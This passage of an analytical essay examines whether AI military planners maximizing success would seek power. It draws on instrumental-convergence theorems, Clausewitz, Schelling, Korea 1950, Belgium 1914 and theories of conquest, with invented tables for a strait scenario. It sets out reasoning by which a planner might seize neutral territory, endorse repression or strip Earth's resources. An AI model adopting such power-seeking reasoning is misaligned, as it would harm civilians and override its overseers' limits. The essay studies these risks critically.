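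Real choices rarely fit either relation, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney also defines looser versions that, like Turner's theorem, ignore which outcome is which. But he proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

An example in his proof is easy to adapt to the strait. Suppose the possible outcomes are free passage, passage for a toll, and closure. One position lets a government rule out any one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. A government that is happy with any kind of passage prefers the first position, because it can rule out closure and be certain of passage, while the second gives it at most a 4/5 chance. A government that insists on free passage prefers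 the second, which gives it a 3/5 chance of free passage instead of 1/2. Which position is more useful depends on how easily the government is satisfied.

Near-absolute power largely escapes this problem. Whatever its goal, an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would do at least as well as it could in any other position, and an agent that came close to such power would do nearly as well. Tarsney's conclusion about agents within reach of such power rests on this reasoning. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world of many competing powers, where trying for more power is risky and closes off other options.

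A known objective limits how much even absolute power is worth to a planner. Plan B already has a 0.90 probability of keeping the strait open, so more power can add at most 0.10. A bid to control the whole region would beat plan B only if its probability of keeping the strait open, counting the cases in which the bid fails, were above 0.90. A great power facing a small coastal state might manage that. If the planner's best modest plan had only a 0.30 probability of keeping the strait open, a much riskier bid could beat it.

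In Tarsney's sense, a person can have power without taking it from anyone else. If a group of friends ordering pizza would all go along with whatever any one of them suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. When people want different things and won't defer to each other, as is normal in war, he thinks gaining power is at least partly a matter of taking it from others.

### From unknown goals to known objectives

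When engineers write a planner's score by hand, we know what it rewards, but when the planner learns its goal in training, we know only that the goal fits what it did there. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) adapts Turner's approach to this partly known case. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent could have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end, and when the coin was somewhere else, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. A planner could similarly learn to seek the enemy's surrender instead of the reopening of the strait if, in all its training wargames, the strait reopened only after the enemy surrendered.

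They consider an agent that enters a new situation and can either shut down or carry on. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent has never visited, so the swapping argument still works for those states. If there are n suitable states that the agent can keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training favor carrying on. With four such states, that is at least 80%. The proof assumes a patient agent, rewards that are never negative, and a new situation from which the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. It also assumes that training picks at random among the goals that fit. That last assumption is the hardest to accept for a military planner because, as Thorstad argues, developers and training data push toward some goals and away from others.

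With a handwritten score, positions can be ranked by one number, the best chance of success from each. The general idea of power then adds nothing to the explanation of that one order. To find out whether the planner prefers occupying the coast to stopping at the mainland bases, we compare their chances of success, 0.96 and 0.94. The number of other goals the coast would serve makes no difference.

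A general claim is still worth having, because a navy buys a planner before it knows which orders the planner will get. The navy would want to know whether the planner will keep recommending the same drastic steps. A useful claim would be that a subgoal raises the chance of success for most of the war objectives a government might plausibly set in a given theater. This is much narrower than Bostrom's claim, and people can check it.

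Inclusion and interiority help most, because they apply to each objective separately and don't assume which goals are likely. A capability that only adds options can't reduce how well any objective can be achieved. Tarsney makes this point about information. An agent can always ignore free information and act as it would have anyway, so the information can't reduce what the agent is able to achieve. Reconnaissance comes close to only adding options when it uses few resources and doesn't alarm the enemy, and so do spare fuel and working radios. Bombing and occupation don't, because they use up forces, provoke reactions and can't be undone.

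Turner and Tadepalli's version of the count can also help, because it lets us restrict the set of objectives. Suppose a fleet has to choose an anchorage before it learns which of six islands it must hold. The eastern anchorage is within reach of two islands, and the western one is within reach of the other four. Each of the six orders is a permutation of the others, and a government could plausibly give any of them. The western anchorage is better for four of the six orders, so it is a reasonable place to wait. Once the fleet is ordered to hold an eastern island, it no longer matters that the western anchorage was better for most of the orders.

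Most war objectives are not so neatly interchangeable. The theorem requires the permuted objectives to belong to the permitted set, and swapping "evacuate our citizens" with "lose the fleet" produces an order that doesn't. Someone then has to go through the objectives one at a time. Here is what that might look like for bombing the mainland, again with invented numbers:

| War objective | Best chance without bombing | Best chance with bombing |
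|---|---|---|
| Keep the strait open for 30 days | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Prevent a landing on an offshore island | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Enforce an arms embargo | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Evacuate citizens from the enemy's main port | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Win the release of a captured crew | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Bombing helps with three of the five objectives, so by a simple count it is a convergent subgoal in this theater. But a simple count weights every objective equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others. If 60% of the government's orders are evacuations and crew releases, bombing makes success less likely for most of the orders the planner receives. The numbers in the table also depend on what the enemy can still do after the bombing and on who joins the war because of it.

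## Destroying the enemy's capabilities

Clausewitz came close to a convergence thesis for war long before anyone proposed one for AI. In the opening chapter of *On War* (1832), he defines war as an act of force to make the enemy do our will. Whether we want a province, a payment or an open strait, an enemy who can still fight can refuse, so the only sure way to get it is to leave him unable to resist. In theory, then, disarming the enemy is the military aim of every war, whatever the war is about.

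This is P3 applied to the enemy's forces. Clausewitz supports it with three "interactions", in which each side's conduct obliges the other to go further. First, a side that uses force without restraint gains an advantage over one that holds back, so the other has to follow, and there is no logical limit to how far they go. Second, an enemy's power to resist is the product of his means and his strength of will. Each side can count the other's guns but has to guess at his will, so each tries to outdo the other. The third interaction, disarmament, matters most for a planner. Until a side has overthrown its enemy, it has to fear being overthrown, so each side's actions are dictated by the other.

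Disarming the enemy is therefore both a precaution and a way to win. Plan A leaves the coastal batteries intact, and they can sink the escorts as well as the merchant ships.

The strength of this pressure depends on the weapons. The economist Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, imagines two gunfighters in a Western town. Whoever shoots first kills the other and survives. If their guns were less deadly, a wounded man could shoot back, and both would have more reason to be careful. Two sides with missile batteries in known positions are like the gunfighters, because whoever fires first may leave the other with nothing to fire. The pressure is weaker when the weapons are on submarines at sea, because a first strike will probably miss them.

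### Why real wars stop short

Clausewitz did not think that real wars fully follow this logic. He says it would hold for a war that broke out with no history between the two sides, was decided by a single blow, and had a final result. Real wars differ on all three points, and they also serve a political purpose. These differences count against separate premises of the argument about AI planners.

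Real enemies know enough about each other to judge the other by what he is and does, instead of preparing for the worst he could conceivably do, so Clausewitz concludes that probabilities replace theoretical extremes. This weakens P4, because an enemy known to be poor or divided is less of a risk if he keeps his weapons. P1 is unaffected, because a planner that ranks plans by their probability of success already reasons as Clausewitz says real commanders do, and it will still choose a plan that is half a percentage point more likely to succeed if it finds one.

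In a real war, a country also can't bring its whole army, its territory and population, and its allies into play at once, so some of the stronger measures are not available yet, contrary to P6. A side that can do more later also has less reason to do everything now. The planner could start with B and move to C if ships were still being hit on day 10. That would leave less residual risk than B alone, which weakens P4 as a reason to start with C. Clausewitz adds that people shrink from an extreme effort while they can still hope to decide the matter later. That denies P1 for human commanders, but engineers can build a planner without this reluctance. He also says that allies often join late, or do more once one side's success has upset the balance, so disarming one enemy may produce another, which counts against P3.

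Results are also not final, because a defeated state may see its defeat as temporary and wait for better times. This is a good objection to P3 when the objective is peace for a generation, since an enemy can rearm. It doesn't apply in the strait, where the objective expires after 30 days and the planner loses nothing if the enemy has new missiles a year later.

The value of the political purpose determines how much effort it deserves, which contradicts P5, and a government that cares little about its aim will give it up sooner, which contradicts P2. Neither restraint works on a planner that has a fixed objective and is scored only on success. But Clausewitz also says that the less we demand of an enemy, the less hard he will try to refuse us. Because this effect depends on the enemy, it improves a modest plan's chance of success whatever the planner's score leaves out. However, the enemy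 must believe that the demand is small, and he may stop believing it once bombs are falling on his command posts.

Clausewitz's explanation for the long pauses in war is more ambiguous. He thinks defense is stronger than attack, so a side can be too weak to attack but still strong enough to hold its ground. That counts against P3 wherever disarming the enemy means attacking him. He also thinks commanders know little about the enemy and tend to overestimate his strength, which makes them hesitate. But a planner that overestimated the enemy's surviving missiles would also overestimate the risk of leaving them alone, and might rank a bigger bombing campaign first.

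### When one side's power is the other's obstacle

War strengthens the convergence argument where its general form is weak. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power will also try to disempower others. Enemies at war are the clearest case, since neither will defer to the other. If one side wants ships to pass and the other has missiles to stop them, each missile destroyed makes passage more likely. The enemy's ability to resist is itself the obstacle, so the planner needs no separate reason to weaken the enemy.

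However, the two sides are rivals only over what they are fighting for. An agent seeking near-absolute power would find almost everyone's capabilities in its way. In the strait, the obstacles are batteries, mines and boats, and an army guarding the enemy's border with another country doesn't stop ships. Because the enemy can replace his losses, the list of targets grows to include the command posts that direct the batteries, and then the state that sells the missiles. Each addition raises the chance of success by less than the one before.

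Some of the enemy's power isn't rivalrous. Schelling points out that opposing strengths can cancel each other, but pain and grief do not. Only one of two armies can be the stronger, but each side may be able to burn the other's cities. He was writing when the United States and the Soviet Union could each devastate the other but not conquer it. A planner could therefore destroy an enemy's entire navy and still leave the enemy able to fire rockets at a friendly port, with one less reason not to.

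Force may also gain an AI less than cooperation would. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a formal model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), which predicts that rational agents will trade and cooperate only as long as this gains them more than taking resources by force. How much they would gain by force depends on how others respond to it.

### Counting reactions

The five plans for the strait had chances of success that allowed for the enemy's reactions but not for anyone else's. Suppose a neighboring great power would tolerate escorts and the destruction of the batteries but might enter the war if the planner's side went further. The chance that it enters is 0.2 under C, 0.3 under D and 0.5 under E. If it does enter, the chance of keeping the strait open falls to 0.5 whichever plan is under way. With p for the chance of intervention, s for the chance of success without it and r for the chance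 of success after it, each plan's total is

(1 − p) × s + p × r

For C this comes to 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.852. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a side strong enough to succeed 95% of the time even if the great power intervened.

| Plan | Success without intervention | Chance of intervention | Total if r = 0.5 | Total if r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: escorts | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
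| B: batteries | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C: mainland command posts and bases | 0.94 | 0.2 | 0.852 | 0.942 |
| D: occupy the coast | 0.96 | 0.3 | 0.822 | 0.957 |
| E: strike the supplier | 0.965 | 0.5 | 0.7325 | 0.9575 |

When r is 0.5, the planner stops at B even though its only objective is still success. P3 is false for everything beyond the batteries, because the extra destruction risks bringing in an opponent who would do more harm to the mission than the destroyed bases could have done. Even a 1 in 11 chance of intervention makes C no better than B, since C gains 0.04 over B if nobody intervenes and loses 0.40 against B if somebody does.

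When r is 0.95, the planner goes back to E. Its lead over D is only 0.0005, or one extra success in 2,000 tries. (C even does slightly better than it would with no intervention, because the example uses the same r for every plan.) With the other numbers fixed, the planner's first choice depends on r as follows:

- B if r is below 0.74
- C if r is between 0.74 and 0.80
- D if r is between 0.80 and about 0.95
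- E if r is higher still

Accounting for reactions therefore restrains a planner if its side has something to fear from them. This gives some protection to small countries with powerful allies, but very little to those whose allies are weak. Because r measures only whether the strait stays open, a planner could choose E even if it expected a 50% chance of war with a great power, provided it estimated that such a war would almost always end with the ships getting through.

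The result also depends on the accuracy of the forecast. If the planner puts the chance of intervention after C at 0.05 when it is really 0.2, C's total appears to be 0.918. The planner then orders or recommends the bombing, and the true chance of success falls from B's 0.90 to 0.852. Comparing more plans can make this worse, because when a planner ranks thousands of options using imperfect forecasts, the top-ranked one is likely to be one whose dangers it has underestimated.

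### Korea in 1950

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and the United Nations Security Council asked members to help repel the attack. By September the defenders held only a corner of the peninsula around the port of Pusan. An American landing at Inchon on September 15 turned the war in their favor, and by the end of the month UN forces under General Douglas MacArthur were back near the 38th parallel, the old dividing line. They had largely done what the Security Council had asked, and could now either stop or go north and destroy what remained of the North Korean army.

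The staff of the National Security Council had already considered how China and the Soviet Union would react. In NSC 81, a paper in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1950, Korea, Volume VII* (1950), they thought China probably wouldn't send troops to occupy the North, but they couldn't rule it out. They thought ground forces could go north without a substantial risk of general war only if the Soviet Union and China both did nothing, which they considered improbable. They recommended letting MacArthur cross the parallel to destroy the North Korean forces if no major Soviet or Chinese forces had entered the North and neither country had announced that it would enter or threatened to oppose him there. Even then, he was to keep operations away from the Chinese and Soviet borders. President Truman approved a revised version on September 11, according to the Naval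 History and Heritage Command's *New Equation*.

South Korean troops crossed the parallel at the beginning of October, and American troops followed about a week later. China's decision on whether to intervene was close. Stalin (1950) asked Mao Zedong on October 1 to consider sending five or six divisions as "volunteers". The Soviet ambassador, Roshchin (1950), passed on Mao's answer in *Ciphered Telegram from Roshchin in Beijing to Filippov* (Stalin's code name). Mao wrote that China had planned to send several divisions once the enemy advanced north of the parallel, but that he now thought it better to wait. He said that his troops were badly equipped, that open conflict with the United States could drag in the Soviet Union, and that China needed peace to recover from war. He added that he had not made a final decision.

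Another telegram from Roshchin shows that by October 8 Mao had made a decision and told Stalin that the troops might start crossing in about a week. *Ciphered Telegram, Roshchin to Filippov (Stalin)* (1950), dated October 13, gives Mao's reasons. He believed that China's Northeast would be under constant threat if American troops reached the border. He said the earlier hesitation came from doubts about the international situation, Soviet assistance and air cover, and that these questions were now clear.

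The warning signs were clear. The Chinese foreign ministry issued a blunt public warning three days before Chinese soldiers began crossing the Yalu River into Korea, and some 80,000 crossed between October 14 and November 1, according to Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*. The U.S. Army's official history records that the Eighth Army, the main American ground force, captured its first three Chinese soldiers on October 25. By November 23 it had captured 96, from six different Chinese armies, and was moving into position for an attack meant to reach the Yalu. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman's War* recounts that within days the Chinese struck with 250,000 troops and MacArthur announced "an entirely new war". UN forces lost the North, and in January 1951 they lost Seoul again. The fighting lasted until July 1953 and ended with a front line not far from the 38th parallel.

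P3 was therefore false for the aim of repelling the invasion. At the end of September, the UN was in roughly the position of plan B, and trying to finish off the enemy's army brought a much larger army into the war. A planner with that aim and a good forecast would have stopped there.

But the aim had grown to a united Korea, which Truman had called for on September 1, and stopping at the parallel could not achieve that. If B has almost no chance of success, a planner that counts only success will go north even if it thinks intervention is likely, because some chance is better than none. NSC 81, however, supported unification only if it could be achieved without a substantial risk of general war. That condition gave great weight to a cost, contrary to P5, and the advance still went to the Yalu. So Korea is evidence about what happens when an army tries to destroy its enemy completely, but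 not about what a pure maximizer would do.

It's also uncertain how far the advance caused the intervention. More than two-thirds of the Chinese force had been in Manchuria, near the border, since July. Stalin was pressing Mao to act, and Soviet help made it easier to agree. The documents also conflict. The Moscow Times' *Archives Show Stalin Urged Mao to Risk World War* describes a Chinese version of the October 2 telegram in which Mao has already decided to send troops. The scholar Alexandre Mansourov thinks the Russian version is genuine and the Chinese one is unreliable, misdated or was never sent. Still, in the Russian version, crossing the parallel was to trigger China's entry, and Mao later gave the menace on the border as his reason. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reproduces long passages from *Arms and Influence*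 in which Schelling similarly says that China came in mainly to keep the Americans from conquering all of Korea, rather than to answer a particular provocation.

Going north most likely raised the chance of intervention a great deal without making it certain, as the example assumes. The September forecast was reasonable. The failure came in revising it in October and November, when the condition in NSC 81 no longer held. Software that re-ranked its plans as each prisoner's statement came in might have done better, but only if it gave those statements more weight than MacArthur's headquarters did. People also choose what intelligence a planner receives.

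After China entered the Korean War, both sides left some of each other's capabilities alone. The United States did not bomb across the Yalu, and the other side did not bomb Pusan, the bases in Japan or American ships at sea. Schelling treats this as bargaining through actions. If American planes had attacked the airfields in Manchuria, the enemy would have had less reason to spare Pusan, through which a large part of the UN's supplies came. A planner that counted the Manchurian airfields only as threats would have missed this reason for leaving them alone.

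### What force can't take

Schelling distinguishes brute force, which takes what you want, from coercion, which threatens to hurt someone unless he gives it to you. "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration", he writes. A blow can disable a man, but to get him to walk to jail you need a hold that hurts only while he resists.

Coercion, unlike destruction, requires the victim to know what you want and to believe that the pain will stop if he complies. If you are going to destroy his forces whatever he does, he has no reason to give in. The threat also works best if you don't have to carry it out, because you can't threaten to destroy something you've already destroyed. Schelling contrasts two strategies attributed to Genghis Khan. Early in his career he killed defeated enemies so that they could never threaten him again. Later he made use of what his enemies wanted by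 making captives walk ahead of his army, so that people in the next town who resisted would have to kill their own relatives first.

This helps to explain why bombing the mainland raised the odds for three of the war objectives considered earlier and lowered them for the other two. Sweeping mines and sinking a landing force require only that the enemy fail to prevent them. But a captured crew normally comes home because the enemy releases it, and an evacuation from the enemy's main port is much easier if he holds his fire. Objectives like these are easier to achieve when the enemy can still make decisions and carry them out.

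Schelling's history also gives some support to the case for disarming the enemy. He argues that in the two world wars, an army had to defeat the opposing army before it could do anything decisive to the enemy nation, so destroying the enemy's forces was the only promising way to make him surrender. With nuclear weapons and long-range delivery, a country can now devastate another without first defeating its army. A planner that learned from the campaigns of 1914 to 1945 might still try to disarm the enemy first in wars where the reason for doing so no longer holds.

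Ending a war usually takes cooperation, even after one side has clearly won. When General Winfield Scott reached the outskirts of Mexico City in 1847, he agreed to halt because an advance might scatter the Mexican government and leave nobody to negotiate with. In 1945 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had a similar fear about Japan, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009) explains. No Japanese unit had surrendered during the Pacific war, so the Chiefs couldn't be sure that a government would surrender or that the troops would obey if it did. Their worst case was having to defeat some 4.5 to 5 million men in Japan, on the Asian mainland and across the Pacific without an organized surrender. In the passages on Isegoria, Schelling says that one thing the United States wanted from Japan was a government that could order those soldiers to stop. Such orders were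 among the few things the Japanese still had to bargain with.

Plan C destroys command posts, so it could have this drawback in the strait. Suppose B's 0.90 breaks down as follows. There is a 0.4 chance that the enemy's leaders see the batteries burning and order a halt, after which the strait stays open with probability 0.99. If they don't, the probability is 0.84:

0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.84 = 0.90

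If C leaves nobody able to give that order, it has to raise the chance of success without a halt from 0.84 to more than 0.90 to beat B. C's original figure of 0.94 assumes that it does. That may be right if the batteries can't fire without orders from the mainland. But if scattered crews have their own launchers and standing orders to keep shooting, destroying the command posts might remove the only people who could stop them. Frightened crews may give up on their own, as soldiers often do, but the Joint Chiefs had good reason not to count on that in Japan.

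A planner can consider all this only if its list of options includes threats, offers and pauses as well as strikes. Military staffs may not think to include them. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, describes military professionals as uneasy with the idea of coercion. To them the word suggests blackmail, and few officers think of killing and dying as a way of communicating. Schelling thought that proud military establishments prefer to defeat the opposing force and leave the rest to politics. If officers with this outlook supply the options, or the past plans that a model learns from, the planner may rank destruction first because nobody gave it an offer to compare with destruction.

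Adding coercion to the planner's list wouldn't necessarily make its plans less harmful. The power to hurt works on people who have something to lose. Schelling's examples include burned villages and the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He considered the bombs attacks on Japan's will more than on its material strength. If a planner's score gives no weight to civilian suffering, a threat against a city could rank above an attack on a missile base.

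## Seizing territory and resources

A planner assigned to keep a strait open has a direct reason to destroy enemy missiles that can close it. A harbor in a neutral country doesn't threaten that mission, so a plan to seize it would rank highly only if the harbor would help somewhere else. The war objective may not even mention the neutral country. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled this kind of situation mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, examining what an agent does with a part of the world when its goal doesn't depend on what happens there.

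### The cheap lunch

The model divides the world into n regions, each in some state s. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region. Its options there depend on the resources it allocates, which can be anything from fuel to technology, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. When the agent stops, it values the final state of each region separately and adds up the results:

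U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent chooses whichever feasible strategy gives the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes that region's term in the sum.

An agent can have reason to take resources from a region it doesn't care about, because it can use them to act in places it does care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action a *cheap lunch* if it needs some resources but preserves them and produces more. Their example is solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make but later generate enough to make up for it.

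If an agent is indifferent to a region that offers a "cheap lunch", and the agent's best strategy leaves the resources needed to take it idle, then at least one optimal strategy gathers resources in that region. This first theorem is weak because another optimal strategy may leave the region alone.

A stronger result uses u, the most the agent can achieve elsewhere without any of the region's resources. If the cheap lunch would make possible a strategy worth more than u, *every* optimal strategy gathers resources in the region. The same holds for an agent that cares a little about the region, provided the strategy is worth more than u + Δ, where Δ is the difference in value between the region's best and worst states.

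Suppose an airfield in a neutral country would raise plan B's chance of keeping the strait open from 0.90 to 0.93. The model has no chance events, so the planner's estimate of this chance is used as the value of the result. If the planner can't rent the airfield, it will seize it if its score ignores the neutral country, or if events there can lower the score by at most 0.02, which is less than the 0.03 gain. If occupying the country lowers the score by 0.05, the planner will stay out.

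An AI military planner with good airfields elsewhere could still have reason to seize a neutral country's. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point in reply to the claim that a powerful AI would leave humanity alone because there is more energy in space. Such an AI could take both the energy in space and the Earth's resources. Anyone arguing that it would spare the Earth has to show that stripping the Earth as well would use more resources than it yields.

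Even an agent that cares about a region may not preserve what its inhabitants value. In the paper's toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit for a unit of energy, which destroys it, or spend a unit to flip a bit. It values only ones, and it values them more in some regions than in others. It burns nearly every bit in a region it doesn't value, and burns or sets to one nearly every bit in a region it does. Either way, anyone who lived in the region and liked the old arrangement would lose it. Similarly, a planner whose score rewarded "stability" in the neutral country might occupy it to impose order.

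The model fits war poorly because its formal definition of a "cheap lunch" requires every step to preserve the resources that went into it, which is stricter than the solar panel example suggests. Captured coal doesn't replace a battalion lost at the border, so hardly any invasion would qualify. Counting net gains over a whole campaign would loosen the definition, but the theorems don't cover that version.

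The more serious problem is that the model's regions affect each other only through the agent's resources. In the model, more resources can't hurt the agent, since it can always leave them unused. But a government that invades one neutral country may alarm others, and leaving a captured airfield unused won't undo that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the model handles other agents only if we assume its agent has some general way of predicting what they will do.

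### Belgium in 1914

In August 1914 Germany invaded Belgium, with which it had no quarrel and whose neutrality Prussia and the other great powers had guaranteed in 1839. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Its General Staff thought Russia would need weeks longer to bring its full army to the front, so they planned to beat France in about six weeks and then move their troops east. France had fortified its border with Germany at Verdun, Toul, Épinal and Belfort, and the way around these fortresses was through Belgium.

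On August 2 Germany demanded free passage, and promised to pay for any damage and leave when the war was over. Belgium refused, and German troops crossed the border on August 4. That day the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told the German parliament that the invasion broke international law, that necessity knows no law, and that Germany would right the wrong once it had reached its military goal. In *War and International Politics*, Mearsheimer (2025) argues that leaders who think a war is necessary for their security tend to choose it even when it is illegal, because no higher authority protects states from each other.

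The theorem about an agent that cares a little describes this decision quite well. Belgium's roads and railways were resources for a campaign in France. Germany's promise of compensation suggests that it gave some weight to the harm to Belgium, but less than to the expected gain. Germany also asked for passage before it invaded, as the model predicts when agreement takes fewer resources than force.

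Germany did not invade the neighboring Netherlands. An earlier version of the plan, by Alfred von Schlieffen, would also have sent troops across the country's southern tip. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, dropped this because he wanted a neutral Netherlands as a "windpipe" through which Germany could import goods during a blockade. A planner can therefore spare a region without caring about it, if the region is more useful left alone. But the change made the attack on Belgium more urgent. The German right wing now had to take a narrower route past the Belgian fortress city of Liège, and the army had to capture the city within days of mobilizing, which left almost no time for diplomacy.

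Britain, whose cabinet had been divided over whether to fight, declared war on August 4 after Germany ignored its demand to respect Belgian neutrality. The last forts at Liège held out until August 16. The Belgian army then withdrew to Antwerp, where it tied down German troops who were needed in France. Damage to the Belgian railways slowed German supplies. The French and British stopped the advance at the Marne in September. Germany now had the long war on two fronts that the plan was meant to avoid, and Britain was blockading it. By then German soldiers had killed more than 5,000 Belgian civilians.

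It's uncertain how much of this would have happened anyway. In the review essay *Mearsheimer's World*, Snyder (2002) describes the opposing alliances before 1914 as a clear case of states balancing against a strong rival. Russia's defeat by Japan had left France too weak to match Germany on the continent, so Britain had a reason to support France whether or not Germany invaded Belgium. German planners expected Britain to fight but thought its small army wouldn't matter in such a short campaign. In the terms of the strait example, they estimated that r, the chance of success after a third party joins in, was high.

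Belgium may even have been the best route into France, since attacking the fortresses could have gone worse. But Germany could also have stayed on the defensive in the west and attacked Russia, as Moltke's uncle had planned when he led the General Staff in the 1880s. Nobody knows whether that would have worked in 1914. A planner asked only how to defeat France quickly would never have compared that plan with an invasion of France.

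### Whether conquest pays

The strongest evidence in Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that occupiers can extract wealth at low cost comes from industrial countries in the twentieth century. His cases include German-occupied Europe in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and the Soviet bloc. He concludes that ruthless invaders can exploit such societies by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. Economic development helps the invaders, because a richer country has more to take and its people, who mostly don't grow their own food, can be forced to choose between working and starving. He considers it a conservative estimate that a conquered country is worth half as much economically as a committed ally.

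Liberman was responding to the "quagmire" view that nationalism makes modern countries too hard to hold. In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Brooks (1999) agrees that mass resistance isn't inevitable but doubts that Liberman's cases prove as much as he thinks. The cases include only countries that an invader conquered and controlled well enough to start extracting wealth. Whatever made France easy to defeat in 1940 probably also made it easy to occupy, and nobody knows how hard Britain would have been to hold. A planner that learned from past occupations would inherit this bias, and would be most overconfident about holding countries that had fought off every invader.

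The only case from after the Second World War, Soviet rule in Eastern Europe, is also the weakest. The Soviet Union took much from East Germany in the first years, but Brooks cites an estimate that by 1980 its empire was costing as much as 3% of Soviet national product, with nearly two-thirds going to Eastern Europe. In 1988 the Soviet premier was shocked by a report that subsidies to the East European allies were $17 billion a year. There were few strikes or uprisings, but this may be because of the subsidies and the large Soviet garrisons.

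Brooks also argues that the most advanced economies have become less rewarding to conquer, even if nobody resists. An invader can ship machines home, but many are of little use without the people trained to run them. Investors won't finance new ideas under a ruler who may confiscate the proceeds, and foreign invaders have particular trouble making credible promises not to, because they usually have short time horizons and no local institutions to restrain them. These obstacles wouldn't protect a country whose wealth comes from oil. *Crude Calculations* (2021) examines why powerful countries no longer conquer such states either. It looks for an explanation in the conqueror's own productivity, which raises the opportunity cost of conquest but also has effects that favor it.

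The dispute over whether conquest is profitable is narrower than the question a planner faces. Liberman's accounts leave out the cost of the fighting and the sanctions that other states impose. According to Brooks, Liberman readily admits that conquest typically isn't profitable once the cost of seizing territory and the reactions of rivals are included. Conquest would have to cover those costs to count as a "cheap lunch", so this admission by the leading defender of profitable conquest counts against treating it as one. But Liberman also leaves out the strategic value of territory, which is usually what a planner would want. An airfield can help keep a strait open without earning any money, and a planner who needs one would care little about declining factories.

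For a planner, then, we should count in military units. Suppose a neutral port would save the fleet long trips to refuel and so put six more escorts in the strait each day. Capturing it takes 12 escorts away for five days, a cost of 60 escort-days. If the town stays quiet, two escorts are enough to guard the port. Over the remaining 25 days of the mission the fleet gains

25 × (6 − 2) − 60 = 40 escort-days

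If people resist and the port needs five escorts to guard it, the result is 25 × (6 − 5) − 60 = −35. The port breaks even on day 20 in the quiet case and on day 65 if people resist. Short missions, and deadlines generally, therefore make seizing territory less attractive. Even in the quiet case, the convoys have less protection for the first five days, and the strait might close before the port is of any use. Benson-Tilsen and Soares deal with this by requiring that a cheap lunch use only resources the rest of the strategy can spare.

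The ugly implication of Liberman's finding is that repression could make the capture worthwhile. If harsh repression would cut the guard from five escorts to two, it would turn a loss of 35 escort-days into a gain of 40. A planner that gives no weight to the townspeople would then recommend both the capture and the repression. Occupied Belgium is one of the cases where Liberman finds that conquest did not pay much, and he attributes this to the Germans not being ruthless enough. The German army had shot thousands of civilians, but Liberman is concerned with how thoroughly the Germans exploited the economy.

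### Power as a means to survival

The political scientist John Mearsheimer has an argument about states that closely resembles instrumental convergence. States differ in ideology and in what they want, but he thinks that all great powers have reason to seek power, even if their only aim is to survive. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer’s Offensive Realism?*, sets out the five assumptions behind it, which come from Mearsheimer's 2001 book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*:

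1. No authority stands above states.
2. Great powers have some ability to attack each other.
3. States can never be sure of each other's intentions.
4. Survival is a great power's primary goal.
5. Great powers are rational. They think strategically, consider what others want, and attend to both the short and the long run.

A state in this position can't call for help if another attacks it, and it can't rule out an attack. Mearsheimer points out that in 1945 the United States was allied with China against Japan, and within five years the relationships had reversed. He concludes that the safest course is to be the strongest state around, so great powers try to dominate their regions and expand when they would gain more than they lose. *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato, 2026) presents a newer theory with a similar conclusion, that great powers almost invariably compete for the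 means to security. Mearsheimer still calls such competition endemic in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026).

Defensive realists, of whom Kenneth Waltz was the most prominent, start from much the same assumptions but conclude that states should stop well short of domination. They argue that if a state gains too much power, others will arm and form coalitions against it, leaving it less safe. Mearsheimer replies that conquest often succeeds, and that such coalitions are hard to form because each state would rather leave the fighting to others. He considers the failed attempts at conquest to have been calculated risks.

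The historical record supports Waltz, at least on bids for regional domination. Slenzok counts five among Mearsheimer's own examples. Napoleonic France, Germany under Wilhelm II, Germany under Hitler, and Japan in the 1930s and 1940s failed, while the United States succeeded against unusually weak neighbors. Slenzok argues that Mearsheimer treats the claim that domination is good to have as if it showed that trying for it is reasonable. Gallow finds the same mistake in arguments about AI. Five cases are a small sample, though, and seizing one port is a much smaller provocation than trying to rule a continent.

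Mearsheimer and Waltz share their assumptions but disagree widely. Snyder says this is because Mearsheimer also assumes, without saying so, that states value security very highly. Waltz's states are satisficers, which stop when they have enough, while Mearsheimer's are maximizers. Snyder suggests thinking of security as the probability that nobody will violate a state's core interests over some period. An ordinary state seeks more security only until the next increase requires a sacrifice greater than its benefit.

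A planner that counts only success has no such stopping point. Its engineers would have built in the assumption that Snyder thinks Mearsheimer's theory lacks, so the theory may describe some planners better than it describes states.

A planner serving one state would share only some of the five listed assumptions. The first two are facts about the world it plans for. Uncertainty about intentions is also real, but it matters less over 30 days than over decades. Mearsheimer's states want surplus power partly because what is enough now may not be enough later, but the planner for the strait has no use for safety after its 30 days end.

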